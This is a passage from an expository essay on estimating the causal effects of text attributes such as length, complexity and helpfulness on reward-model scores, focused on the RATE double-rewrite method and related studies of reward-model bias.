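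In simulations with a true effect of 5, adjusting for the full embeddings gave an average error of about 4. After the subtraction, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.6, depending on which language model wrote the responses. This is a large improvement, but the simulations favoured the method. Feldman and colleagues computed the simulated outcomes from the treatment and the embeddings left after the subtraction, so nothing the subtraction removed could affect the outcome.

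In real texts, the subtraction could remove part of a quality that needs to be adjusted for. In the complaints where politeness always adds 0.10 and details always add 0.40, polite complaints have details less often, so politeness partly predicts details, and the subtraction removes the part it predicts. A linear regression on politeness and what remains of details then gives the natural effect, −0.14, instead of the isolated effect, 0.10. Neubrander and colleagues object more generally that the qualities one needs to adjust for predict the treatment by definition, so erasing everything that predicts the treatment erases them too. Feldman and colleagues' bound allows for this, because $\delta$ would be large, but nobody can calculate $\delta$ without knowing which other qualities matter.

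The subtraction also failed for some features that responded poorly to strengthening. Feldman and colleagues left these features out of their main results. For one of the three language models, the average error on them was 379, compared with 1.8 for the full embeddings and 0.8 when only the direction in which the embeddings varied most was dropped.

### What each effect depends on

The natural effect requires the fewest choices. It has a single value once researchers fix the coding rule, the collection of texts and the readers. But it can change even if how readers react stays the same. For example, if polite customers began to include more details, the natural effect of politeness would rise.

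The isolated effect also requires a description of the rest of the text and a mix $P^*$. These may not be enough, because $m(1,c)$ has to be a single number. Lin and colleagues call this requirement the consistency condition and say it is the hardest of their assumptions to satisfy. For example, "polite, with details" covers both an apologetic letter and a flattering one, and clerks may respond to them differently. Researchers have to either make the description fuller, which reduces overlap, or say how they average over the texts that fit it.

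Telling people to write politely has a well-defined effect once the instruction, the writers and the readers are specified, and that effect includes everything the writers do in response. Perceived politeness also has a well-defined effect if clerks form an overall impression of politeness and act on it. If they react separately to the thanks and the apology, the effect depends on which of these changes, just as the effect of total cholesterol depends on which component changes.

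One can also make the edit itself the treatment. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, write $g(W)$ for the text that a language model returns when someone asks it to rewrite $W$, for example to express more anger and preserve everything else. They define the effect as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(g(W))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(W)]$$

This doesn't require dividing a text into anger and the rest. It is well defined for a given collection, prompt and language model, as long as one averages over any randomness in the rewriting. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrite may change more than anger. They found no significant bias when they inspected their own rewrites, but advise later users to check theirs. They also had to predict how readers would respond to the rewritten texts, whereas a reward model can score a rewrite directly.

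## Response length: measuring an effect by rewriting twice

Length is easier to define than politeness, because people can count words, characters or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). But a writer can reach the same count in different ways. Each of these answers expands the six words "Boil the eggs for nine minutes" to fifteen:

| What the writer adds | Answer |
|---|---|
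| Repetition | Boil the eggs for nine minutes. Nine minutes is how long the eggs should boil. |
| Hedging | In most cases, it is probably best to boil the eggs for about nine minutes. |
| An example | Boil the eggs for nine minutes. For example, start at 8:00 and stop at 8:09. |
| A new fact | Boil the eggs for nine minutes, or a little longer if you live at altitude. |

The last answer helps a cook who lives in the mountains, while the first gives no one new information, so a reward model may well score them differently.

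Most evidence that reward models favour length comes from comparing different responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.37 between length and score in one recent reward model, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces such correlations to the first uses of human comparisons to train language models. The association depends on which responses one collects. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave lower scores to longer answers to mathematical problems. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), verbosity is associated with the preferred response in one collection of comparisons and with the rejected response in another. Length may reflect thoroughness in an answer to a history question and confusion in a proof.

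Reber and colleagues use the term "naive estimate" for the average score of long responses minus that of short ones. They designed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to estimate the average treatment effect instead.

### Rewriting once and rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to make short answers longer and long answers shorter "but change *nothing* else". The simplest estimate is the longer text's score minus the shorter one's for each pair of original and rewrite.

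When GPT-4o rewrites a response to change its length, it also corrects spelling, removes stray formatting codes and spells out abbreviations, so that "WoW" becomes "World of Warcraft". If a reward model favors tidy text, a short answer may score higher after the rewrite because of the tidying rather than the extra length.

One of the examples explains why it feels good to shake your limbs after stretching. The original has about 70 words, and ArmoRM scored it 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version, with about 117 words, scored 0.127. When GPT-4o then cut that version to 56 words, the score rose to 0.138. Since lengthening and shortening both raised the score, something about GPT-4o's prose probably helped. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of comparing the longer one with the original, removes that advantage and changes the estimated effect of length from +0.013 to −0.011.

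RATE makes this second comparison for every response. Let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be the longer version of $y$ that the rewriter produces and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ the shorter version. For a response that was short to begin with, the estimated effect is

$$R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

and for one that was long to begin with, it is

$$R\big(x,\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

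Both formulas subtract the score of a shorter rewrite from the score of a longer one, and neither uses the original's score. RATE averages the results separately for short and long originals, because length may affect the score more in one group than in the other. It then weights the two averages by group size to get the average treatment effect. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

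### Why shared errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts to justify the second rewrite. $W$ is the attribute, here 1 for long and 0 for short. $Z$ is everything else that the rewriter leaves unchanged, such as topic and language. $\xi$ is everything else it may change, such as spelling and word choice.

They assume that the score is a sum of two terms:

$$R = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_{\xi}(x,\xi)$$

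So correct spelling, for example, adds the same amount to a long response as to a short one. Length can still matter more for some topics than for others, because $W$ and $Z$ share a term.

They also assume that every rewrite replaces $\xi$ with a random draw from the same distribution, whatever text it starts from and whether it lengthens or shortens. Let $g$ be the average of $R_{\xi}(x,\xi)$ over that distribution, which is roughly what GPT-4o's writing habits are worth to the reward model. For a short response whose undisturbed features are $z$, the average scores of the two rewrites are

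$$\text{longer rewrite:}\quad R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) + g$$

$$\text{shorter rewrite of that:}\quad R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + g$$

Subtracting the second score from the first removes $g$ and leaves $R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z)$, which is exactly the effect of changing the original's length while keeping its $z$ and $\xi$ fixed. If we subtract the original's score instead, $g$ does not cancel, and the estimate is off by $g - R_{\xi}(x,\xi)$, the amount that the original gains from GPT-4o's habits. The argument for long originals is the same with the order of the rewrites reversed.

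Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions RATE is correct on average, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ responses. The proof treats the two rewrites' off-target changes as independent draws, but the cancellation works even if the second rewrite copies many phrases from the first, as long as the off-target changes have the same average value in both.

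### Two tests with known answers

In the first test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. The typos should affect the score from a reward model called FsfairX, but the first letter should not. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o was asked to rewrite it to begin with a consonant, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

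Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero. Across the whole collection, as the researchers added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

The second test, on length, replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative, because a review's length should hardly affect that classification. Reber and colleagues assembled eleven collections of film reviews, each with 9,374 reviews according to the main text but 9,148 according to the appendix. In the first collection, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive estimate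 varied greatly across the collections. Both rewriting methods gave effects near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate, unlike RATE's, drifted downwards as length and sentiment became more closely linked.

These tests are good evidence that a second rewrite removes the errors it is meant to remove, but neither is a hard test for length. GPT-4o corrects typos in the first rewrite and is unlikely to reintroduce them in the second. The classifier is an easy case because three more sentences about a film's plot don't make a review more positive. Length therefore has a determinate effect on that outcome, about zero, whatever GPT-4o adds. Developers build reward models to respond to what an answer contains, so the added material is likely to affect the reward.

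### Length in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time, using film reviews and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They divided each effect by the spread of the scores because the models use different scales. FsfairX gives scores like −5.6, for example, and ArmoRM like 0.12. The naive estimates of the effect of length were much larger than RATE's, and they suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons.

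This affects how to judge attempts to remove the bias. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. RATE indicates that the new model reduces the length preference less than the naive comparison suggests, and that it may penalise complexity as a side effect.

The paper also prints ArmoRM's scores for eight answers drawn at random from the Reddit collection, four short and four long. They are too few to say much about ArmoRM, but they show how far apart the methods can be. These are the averages:

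| | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 (longer) | 0.134 (shorter) | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 (shorter) | 0.114 (longer) | +0.009 | 0.000 |

Rewriting once gives a positive effect of length for all eight answers, with an average of 0.019. Rewriting twice gives a positive effect for five of the eight, and the average of 0.002 is indistinguishable from zero, given a standard error of about 0.003.

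### What lengthening adds and shortening removes

RATE assumes that off-target changes come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the length. This is plausible for spelling but not for content. To lengthen an answer, a rewriter has to put something in, and to shorten it, the rewriter has to take something out. If GPT-4o tends to add information when it lengthens and drop information when it shortens, the off-target changes have one average value after lengthening, $g_1$, and another after shortening, $g_0$. RATE's estimate is then, on average,

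$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + (g_1 - g_0)$$

A larger sample doesn't remove the extra term. A more capable rewriter might not change the spelling, but it would still have to add something to make the response longer.

The size of the error depends on how much of the added material remains after the second rewrite. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each fact and subtracts 0.02 points for each word. A 50-word answer with three facts scores 2. The rewriter expands it to 100 words and adds two facts, raising the score to 3. The rewriter then cuts the answer back to 50 words.

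| Added facts that survive the cut | Score after the cut | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | −1 |
| One | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | +1 |

Under this reward model, fifty extra words with the same facts always lower the score by one point. RATE measures this effect correctly only if the shortening rewrite keeps both added facts, so that the two texts it compares differ only in wordiness. If one fact survives, length appears to have no effect, and if neither does, length appears to raise the score. The score is a sum, so RATE's assumption that the two terms add holds, and the error comes entirely from what the rewriter adds and removes.

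Some of the real examples fall between these extremes. One short answer lists "smaller form factors" among the advantages of solid-state drives without explaining the benefit. GPT-4o's longer version explains that small drives suit compact devices, and its shortened version keeps that explanation. The original scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the shortened version 0.163, so most of the gain remained after the answer became short again.

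The averages for the eight answers show a similar pattern. The short answers ended up 0.025 higher after GPT-4o lengthened and then shortened them, while the long answers ended up 0.009 lower after it shortened and then lengthened them. This is consistent with a longer intermediate version adding information that stays in the final answer, and a shorter one losing some. But the short originals were also more carelessly written, so they had more to gain from tidying, and only two of the four long answers lost points.

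Content can't belong to $Z$, because the rewriter changes it. Counting it as part of $W$ might save the assumption, but the attribute would then be length together with whatever GPT-4o adds when asked for a longer answer.

RATE still measures a definite effect, that of the second edit. For short originals, this is how much the score falls when GPT-4o shortens its own longer version. For long originals, it is how much the score rises when GPT-4o lengthens its own shorter version. As with the hospitals and their surgeons, a different rewriter may use a different mix of repetition, hedging and new facts, and get a different result from the same reward model.

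The number of words added or removed also varies. In the stretching example, GPT-4o added about 45 words and then removed about 60, so the second rewrite was shorter than the original. The "effect of length" in RATE is the effect of however many words the rewriter adds or removes.

Reber and colleagues therefore have good reason to say that naive comparisons can greatly exaggerate the effect of length. A RATE estimate near zero is weaker evidence that a reward model has no length bias, because the model could also be penalising padding and rewarding information, with the two effects roughly cancelling in GPT-4o's edits.

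### Trying to hold the content fixed

Length bias usually means that a longer response gets a higher score even though it is no more informative. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use this definition in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They treat content and length as separate causes of the text, and observe that in ordinary writing changing one usually changes the other. To separate them, they instructed GPT-4o-mini to change the length of responses while preserving the meaning, by adding or deleting filler, using redundant phrases or simplifying them, repeating or pruning sentences, paraphrasing, and changing the format. These instructions rule out new facts, so the treatment is much more specific than "longer".

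Kim and colleagues started with pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and made nine or ten such edits for each pair. They scored the results with a reference reward model, OpenLLaMA-3B, and called a pair length-biased if more than half of the edits reversed the model's preference. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47 per cent) met this condition. This figure applies only to pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

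Their counts also roughly indicate whether different kinds of padding have similar effects. The length-biased pairs account for 198,778 reversals, or about 8.4 per pair. If these pairs had as many edits as the rest, nearly nine in ten edits reversed the preference, so the kind of edit GPT-4o-mini made mattered little in these pairs.

But each comparison is between an edited response and an unedited one, as in the single-rewrite method, which gave misleading results in the typo test. GPT-4o-mini may have caused some reversals by changing the style of the response as well as its length. Editing responses without changing their length or meaning would show how many reversals come from rewriting alone.

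A rewriter told to preserve content may still change it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrite in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* on four newer reward models and three language models acting as judges. They describe the intended change as adding redundant phrases to a concise answer. In their sample pair, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one adds facts, examples and more technical language, mentioning jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and cortisol. It also hedges, saying only that people "may experience" the benefits.

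Bharadwaj and colleagues report that models preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. The longer versions also contained added facts, so this figure doesn't show a preference for empty words. Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs, and found that the models' choices often differed from the majority's. For the language-model judges, length was one of the two attributes with the largest disagreement. This result is stronger because it doesn't depend on what GPT-4o added. The people and the models chose between the same two texts, so they did disagree, though we can't tell whether it was about the extra words or the extra facts.

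A researcher can also vary what the added words say. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested reward models with two kinds of rewrite, one that lengthens a response and one that lengthens it while drifting off topic. A single instruction to make the response longer would mix the two. They report that their own reward model is robust to both.

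Their theory, however, assumes that features such as verbosity are independent of what the prompt asks for, and some prompts ask for detail. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes earlier work in which two methods of suppressing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

### Changing length inside the model

Another approach changes the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) finds a direction in the internal activity of language models acting as judges that tracks response length. Removing that direction changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. This resembles Pearl's operation and is evidence that these judges compute something close to length and use it in their verdicts.

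The direction may also encode information other than length. Detailed answers tend to be long, so removing what tracks length may remove part of what tracks detail, and the slight reverse bias may reflect this. Even removing only length information would show only how the judge uses its internal measure of length. It would not predict what happens when a writer adds nine words about boiling eggs, because those words also change the answer's content.

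For that prediction, researchers could run RATE separately for each way of lengthening a response. They could ask the rewriter to add 50 words of repetition in one run, and 50 words of hedging, examples or new facts in the others, then check that it complied and compare the four estimates. If the estimates agreed, adding 50 words would have a well-defined effect on that reward model's score, at least across those four ways of adding them. If they disagreed, the effect would depend on which kind of words were added, and a more precise word count would not resolve it.

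## Complexity: one word for several different edits

Rating a response's complexity takes judgment, unlike counting its words. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes 37,120 responses that about 200 people in the United States scored for NVIDIA, from 0 to 4 on each of five attributes, including complexity. Reber and colleagues used these responses when they applied RATE, their double-rewrite method, to complexity.

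Wang and colleagues use the word in three ways. In their introduction, complexity is a response's "intellectual depth", which depends on whether someone would need expertise to write it. Their instructions to the raters are mostly about language. A simple response has "vocabulary and sentence structure that children can understand", and a complex one has "sophisticated language with enhanced vocabulary". To measure the complexity of a language model's answers, they use the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a formula that estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

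$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The rating scale combines the first two meanings. Levels 0 to 2 depend on who could understand the response, from a child to someone who has finished high school, while levels 3 and 4 depend largely on who could have written it. A physicist's plain explanation of a difficult idea might therefore deserve a 0 for its language and a 4 for its expertise, although the description of level 4 also includes technical vocabulary.

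In one of the examples that Wang and colleagues gave the raters, the complexity ratings and the grade-level formula rank two good summaries of a passage about blue light in opposite orders. The summary rated 3 for complexity explains that screens emit more blue light because they use liquid crystal displays. The summary rated 2 leaves out the displays but has slightly longer words and sentences. The formula puts the first summary at about grade 12.3 and the second at about 13.1. The gap is small, but the example was meant to teach raters what the ratings mean.

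At least four kinds of edit could count as making a response more complex. The table shows each edit applied to the same sentence, with the reading grade of the result.

| Edit | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bread rises because yeast makes gas. | 2.5 |
| Rarer words | Loaves distend because leaven exudes gas. | 6.4 |
| Longer sentence | Bread, when it is left to stand, rises because the yeast that is in it makes gas. | 4.2 |
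| Technical depth | Bread rises because yeast ferments sugar into ethanol and carbon dioxide. | 11.2 |
| More steps of reasoning | Yeast makes gas. Dough traps the gas. Trapped gas takes up room. So bread rises. | −1.5 |

The formula rates the extra reasoning as simpler than the original because its words and sentences are short. Only the last two edits give the reader much new information. A reward model that responds to information might raise its score for those two and lower it for "leaven exudes gas".

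### What the rewriters wrote

To change sentiment, Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o: "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." Their paper doesn't give the instruction for complexity, but it includes eleven randomly chosen complexity rewrites, ten of them cut off after a line or two. In these, GPT-4o mostly replaced plain words with grander ones. A football team that had "made a gift" to a children's charity "bestowed a philanthropic gift upon" it, and a woman who had married a prince "entered into matrimony with" him. A coffeehouse in Wicker Park became "nestled in the vibrant enclave of Wicker Park", which is also a more flattering description.

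The rewrite printed in full answers a user who asked whether an article about separation anxiety had a biased tone. In GPT-4o's complex version, the article "meticulously conveys information" and has an "objective disposition". Its simplified version makes the same points in the same order, and both versions are five sentences long. Neither adds a technical idea or a step of reasoning.

ArmoRM scored the complex version 0.162 and the simplified one 0.154, but the two differ in more than vocabulary. The complex version opens with "Certainly", which sounds like a yes, and then denies that the tone is biased. It is also closer to the 100-word minimum the user had asked for, with 88 words to the simplified version's 77.

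Wang and colleagues trained a language model on the ratings so that a user could request a level of each attribute, and this model produced a different kind of complexity. When asked what gravity is at low complexity, it wrote that gravity pulls things together, keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. At high complexity, it described gravity as a result of the curvature of spacetime. The second answer has more technical depth, but it also gives a different account of the physics.

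One answer about gravity doesn't establish what this model usually does. The tasks also differed, since the NVIDIA model was writing a new answer while GPT-4o had to preserve an old one. That difference matters because a rewriter that must change nothing else can hardly introduce spacetime, which would add new content, but it can replace "married" without changing the facts. Trying to isolate complexity this way therefore probably favours ornate wording over depth.

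Wording can also become more complex while the answers get worse. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without the correctness ratings, the reading grade of its answers rose from 8.7 to 9.0, but GPT-4's average mark for them fell from 7.54 to 6.92 out of 10. They warn that a language model could learn to produce complex-sounding text with little basis in fact.

### An average over the rewriter's habits

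When a researcher asks a language model to make a response more complex, the instruction is the treatment and the text that comes back is the version. The estimate is therefore an average over versions, like the effect of surgery at a hospital with several surgeons. Suppose that each rewrite uses one kind of edit. If $\pi_k$ is the share of rewrites that use edit $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the average change in reward from that edit, then

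$$\text{estimated effect} = \sum_k \pi_k\,\delta_k$$

This assumes that the double rewrite has removed errors such as corrected spelling. The shares $\pi_k$ depend on the rewriter, not on the reward model.

In this invented example, two rewriters receive the same instruction and the same responses, and one reward model scores their work.

| Edit | Change in reward | Rewriter A | Rewriter B |
|---|---|---|---|
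| Rarer words | +0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| Longer sentences | −0.6 | 10% | 60% |
| Technical depth | +0.9 | 30% | 10% |
| **Estimated effect of complexity** | | **+0.45** | **−0.15** |

The calculation is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Rewriter A and 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.15 for Rewriter B. A researcher using A would report that the reward model rewards complexity, while one using B would report that it penalises complexity, and a larger sample would not resolve the disagreement.

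Reber and colleagues recommend making the instruction clearer. That would help here only if the wording were specific enough to determine which kind of edit the rewriter makes. Otherwise, the definition of the treatment must also include the rewriter.

A comparison of two reward models still depends on the rewriter, even when both models score the same rewrites. Suppose a second reward model adds 0.1 for every kind of edit. On Rewriter A's texts, it rewards complexity less than the first model does (0.10 against 0.45), but on Rewriter B's it rewards complexity more (0.10 against −0.15).

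In a labelled collection, raters label text that has already been written, so the mix of versions depends on how the responses in that collection came to be complex. If 80 per cent of the complex responses were labelled complex because of technical depth, and 10 per cent each because of rare words and long sentences, the average would be 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9 = +0.70. Even a comparison that adjusted perfectly for everything else would therefore give a third answer for the same reward model.

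RATE uses both labels and rewrites, which may not involve the same kind of complexity. A response's label determines whether GPT-4o first complicates or simplifies it, but not how GPT-4o does so. Suppose an answer is labeled 4 because it explains gravity through the curvature of spacetime. GPT-4o simplifies it to "gravity pulls things together", then makes that sentence complex again. It might restore the physics, but it might equally write that gravity "exerts an attractive influence upon all bodies". In that case RATE compares grand words with plain ones, although the response was labeled complex for its depth.

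Real rewrites also mix several edits, and the effects may not add up. Long sentences might lower the score only when they are full of rare words. A researcher then couldn't predict the effect of both edits together from the effect of each alone, and would have to treat the combination as a separate version.

### What RATE found

RATE's results for complexity differ between reward models. NCSOFT's model appears to penalise it, while Reber and colleagues say ArmoRM reduces length bias without discouraging complexity.

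Whether the penalty is a defect depends on what NCSOFT's model penalises. If it penalises ornate wording such as "bestowed a philanthropic gift upon", many editors would object to the same phrase. If it also penalises technical depth, an assistant trained on its scores might learn to give experts shallow answers. The printed rewrites make it more likely that the model penalises only ornate wording, but they are a small sample, and an average over GPT-4o's edits can't rule out a penalty on technical depth.

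ArmoRM scored the complex version higher than the simplified one for eight of the eleven printed rewrites. The average difference was 0.006, with a standard error of 0.004, so these samples alone don't show that ArmoRM favours GPT-4o's kind of complexity. All eleven originals were labelled simple, so they provide no evidence about complex originals.

The individual differences range from −0.016 to +0.025. The largest gain came from the response about the coffeehouse in a "vibrant enclave", and the largest loss came from the one-word response "Drama". To make that word more complex, GPT-4o wrote an answer from scratch about drama "in its myriad forms and multifaceted expressions", which it then simplified.

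### A test that both rewriters would pass

Complexity and helpfulness are weakly correlated in the HelpSteer ratings (0.24), and more weakly in a successor dataset (0.18). *HelpSteer2* (2024) interprets the drop as a sign that complexity influenced raters less when they judged helpfulness. The drop could also be due to the narrower spread of the complexity ratings, whose standard deviation fell from 0.82 to 0.70. A narrower spread tends to weaken a correlation even if people judge the same way as before.

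Reber and colleagues made the association much stronger to see whether it would bias RATE's estimates. As in their test with film reviews, they assembled eleven collections, each of 5,148 responses from HelpSteer. From the first collection to the last, the share of complex responses that were helpful rose from half to all, and the share of simple ones fell from half to none. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect on ArmoRM's scores changed considerably across the collections, while RATE's stayed about the same.

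Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM, so we can't check the estimate against it. But the estimate stayed stable as helpfulness became more associated with complexity, which is good evidence that the association didn't distort it. The experiment did not test the estimate for complexity, but one could easily reverse the experiment to do so, varying how many of the complex responses are helpful.

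The reversed test would not reveal that the estimate depends on the rewriter, as the two invented rewriters show. Suppose each applies its own mix of edits to helpful and unhelpful responses alike, and each edit has the same effect on both. The estimate would be +0.45 in all eleven collections with Rewriter A and −0.15 in all eleven with Rewriter B. Each researcher would see a steady estimate and might take it as confirmation. The test changes which responses are rewritten but uses the same rewriter throughout, so the mix of edits stays the same.

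Testing whether the estimate depends on the rewriter requires changing the rewriter while keeping the responses and the reward model the same. Different estimates would show that it does, but similar estimates would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, because language models can share habits, such as adding words like "vibrant" and "seamlessly". Rewriters with the same habit would give similar estimates without covering the other ways to make a response complex. Asking for each kind of edit separately, as one could for length, avoids this problem and gives the values of $\delta_k$.

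### Narrower edits

Jargon is one part of complexity that researchers have tested separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues define it as specialised terminology used even when an answer doesn't need it. They applied the double rewrite to answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and tried to keep the two versions of each answer about equally long. The four reward models they tested chose the version with jargon more often than people did, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs.

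The comparisons used to train these reward models may explain this. In a sample of 2,500, people chose the response with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one of the two contained it. The responses with jargon may have been better in other ways, but a reward model could still have learned to favour the jargon itself.

Jargon is more specific than complexity, but there are still different ways to add it. In the sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the plain answer says that exercise helps to maintain a healthy blood pressure and body weight. The other says, among other things, that exercise "promotes adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. This phrase uses rarer words, but it also adds information about how exercise affects weight. A different rewriter might have only replaced "blood pressure" with "arterial pressure".

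The same reward models also chose vague answers, defined in this study as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones, more often than people did. So the models tended to favour adding technical words but removing specific claims, although a technically deep answer would normally contain both. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they reward a single quality called complexity, but it isn't conclusive. The vagueness test used different questions, mostly about research on language processing, and a vague answer may score well because it covers more topics.

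These findings can't be compared directly with RATE's results for complexity because the reward models and the measures differ. Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often the edited version wins, while RATE averages how much the score changes. In the invented example, if a rewriter used rarer words 60 per cent of the time and longer sentences 40 per cent of the time, the average change would be 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, but the more complex version would still win 60 per cent of the time.

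RewardExplainer, a method from He and colleagues, starts from a reward model's preferences and looks for features that explain them, rather than starting from a word such as "complexity". The researchers generated explanations for 50 pairs of responses scored by RM-Mistral-7B, filtered them using edited responses, and grouped those that remained into six possible biases. They argue that such descriptions are more "concrete, directional, and actionable" than coarse attributes such as length or confidence.

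A concrete description leaves a rewriter less freedom, but different edits can still fit it. A bias described as "adds technical terms" would cover both renaming things the response already mentions and introducing new things.

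## Helpfulness: a quality that cannot be changed alone

A 200-word bread recipe is 200 words long whatever the user asked, but it helps only a user who wants to bake. Reber and colleagues give a similar example, and for this reason they let an attribute depend on both the prompt and the response, $W(x,y)$.

Helpfulness is also a judgment, not a descriptive property like length. Someone who calls a response helpful is saying that it does its job well, and should be able to say why. For example, it may be accurate or answer the question the user meant to ask. If two responses to the same prompt from the same user differ in helpfulness, they must also differ in some other way, such as a fact that only one of them contains. A rewriter can therefore make a response more helpful only by changing something else about it.

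### Changing the prompt instead

You can change how helpful a response is without touching its text if you attach it to a different prompt. Suppose a reward model gives these invented scores:

| | Question about baking | Question about the Revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 3 | −4 |
| Essay on the Revolution | −1 | 2 |

The recipe loses 7 points when it answers the wrong question. Not all of that loss need be due to helpfulness, because each score may include an arbitrary amount that depends only on the prompt. Comparing both texts under both prompts removes that amount:

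$$[3-(-1)] - [(-4)-2] = 10$$

Suppose each score is the sum of an amount for the prompt, an amount for the text and a bonus for answering the question asked. The result then includes the bonus twice, so the bonus is 5 points. The other 2 points of the recipe's loss come from the prompt. The comparison also cancels out anything that raises a text's score equally under both prompts, such as tidy formatting.

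This cleanly measures only the crudest part of helpfulness. Two recipes may both answer the question about baking while one gives the wrong oven temperature. Measuring how that error affects the score requires editing the text.

### Nothing left to change

Reber and colleagues say that when the attribute is helpfulness, the two copies of a response should still match in writing style, sentiment, topic and so on. Taken literally, their requirement that everything else stay the same also covers accuracy, clarity, completeness and anything else that makes a response helpful. But copies that match in all of those are equally helpful, so the pair that the formula requires doesn't exist.

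Their notation hides the difficulty, because it treats the attribute $W$ as a switch that one can flip while the response's other features, $Z$ and $\xi$, stay put. But helpfulness depends on those features and the prompt:

$$W = h(x, Z, \xi)$$

Together, $x$, $Z$ and $\xi$ determine $W$. Asking for a more helpful response without changing any of them is like asking for a higher total cholesterol with the same HDL and LDL. People also disagree about $h$, whereas everyone agrees how to add up cholesterol. For example, a beginner may want every step of a proof, while an expert may want only the idea.

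A researcher studying helpfulness can't hold a response's facts, topic and accuracy fixed, because they are what makes the response helpful. The problem is milder for length, because a writer can pad a response while keeping these features much the same, and they are the ones a researcher studying length most wants to hold fixed.

On a more charitable reading, only style, sentiment and topic have to match, and the rest may vary. Suitable pairs then exist, but the researcher has decided in advance which features can contribute to helpfulness. For example, one response in the samples from Reber and colleagues begins "I am sorry to hear that you are struggling with your grief". This sympathy is probably part of what makes the response helpful, and a rule that sentiment must stay the same would exclude it.

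### A parallel argument about race

Researchers who study discrimination have argued about a similar requirement. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes a counterfactual account in which finding out whether race caused someone's worse treatment means asking how others would have treated that person "had their race and only their race been different". Kohler-Hausmann argues in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) that this question makes no sense.

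The usual objection is that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of, say, a police stop. Researchers get round this by showing decision-makers candidates with identical credentials but different signs of race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that there is no such thing as the same person with only their race changed. She sees race as a social category produced by a long history, not a bodily trait like freckles. It affects a person's schooling, housing and medical care, as well as how others interpret what they do. If all that is removed, only the signs of the category are left, such as skin colour or a name.

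She compares this to asking how being Germany rather than Uruguay affects some national outcome. To isolate "Germanness", a researcher would have to remove each country's history, institutions, culture and language, and it is hard to see what would be left. It is equally hard to see what helpfulness would be in a response without its accuracy, clarity and completeness.

Kohler-Hausmann thinks that race can still explain things, in the way that fragility does. A wine glass may break because a spoon struck it, and also because it was fragile. The strike is an event separate from the glass, but fragility consists in the glass's molecular structure, so an explanation that mentions fragility refers to that structure. She calls this second kind of explanation constitutive.

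"The response scored well because it was helpful" may be an explanation of this kind. It refers to the features that made the response helpful, without treating helpfulness as a separate cause of the score. It can be true, and it can be informative because it rules out other explanations, such as that the response scored well because it flattered the user. But it gives no reason to expect a number for how much helpfulness adds to the score once those features are accounted for.

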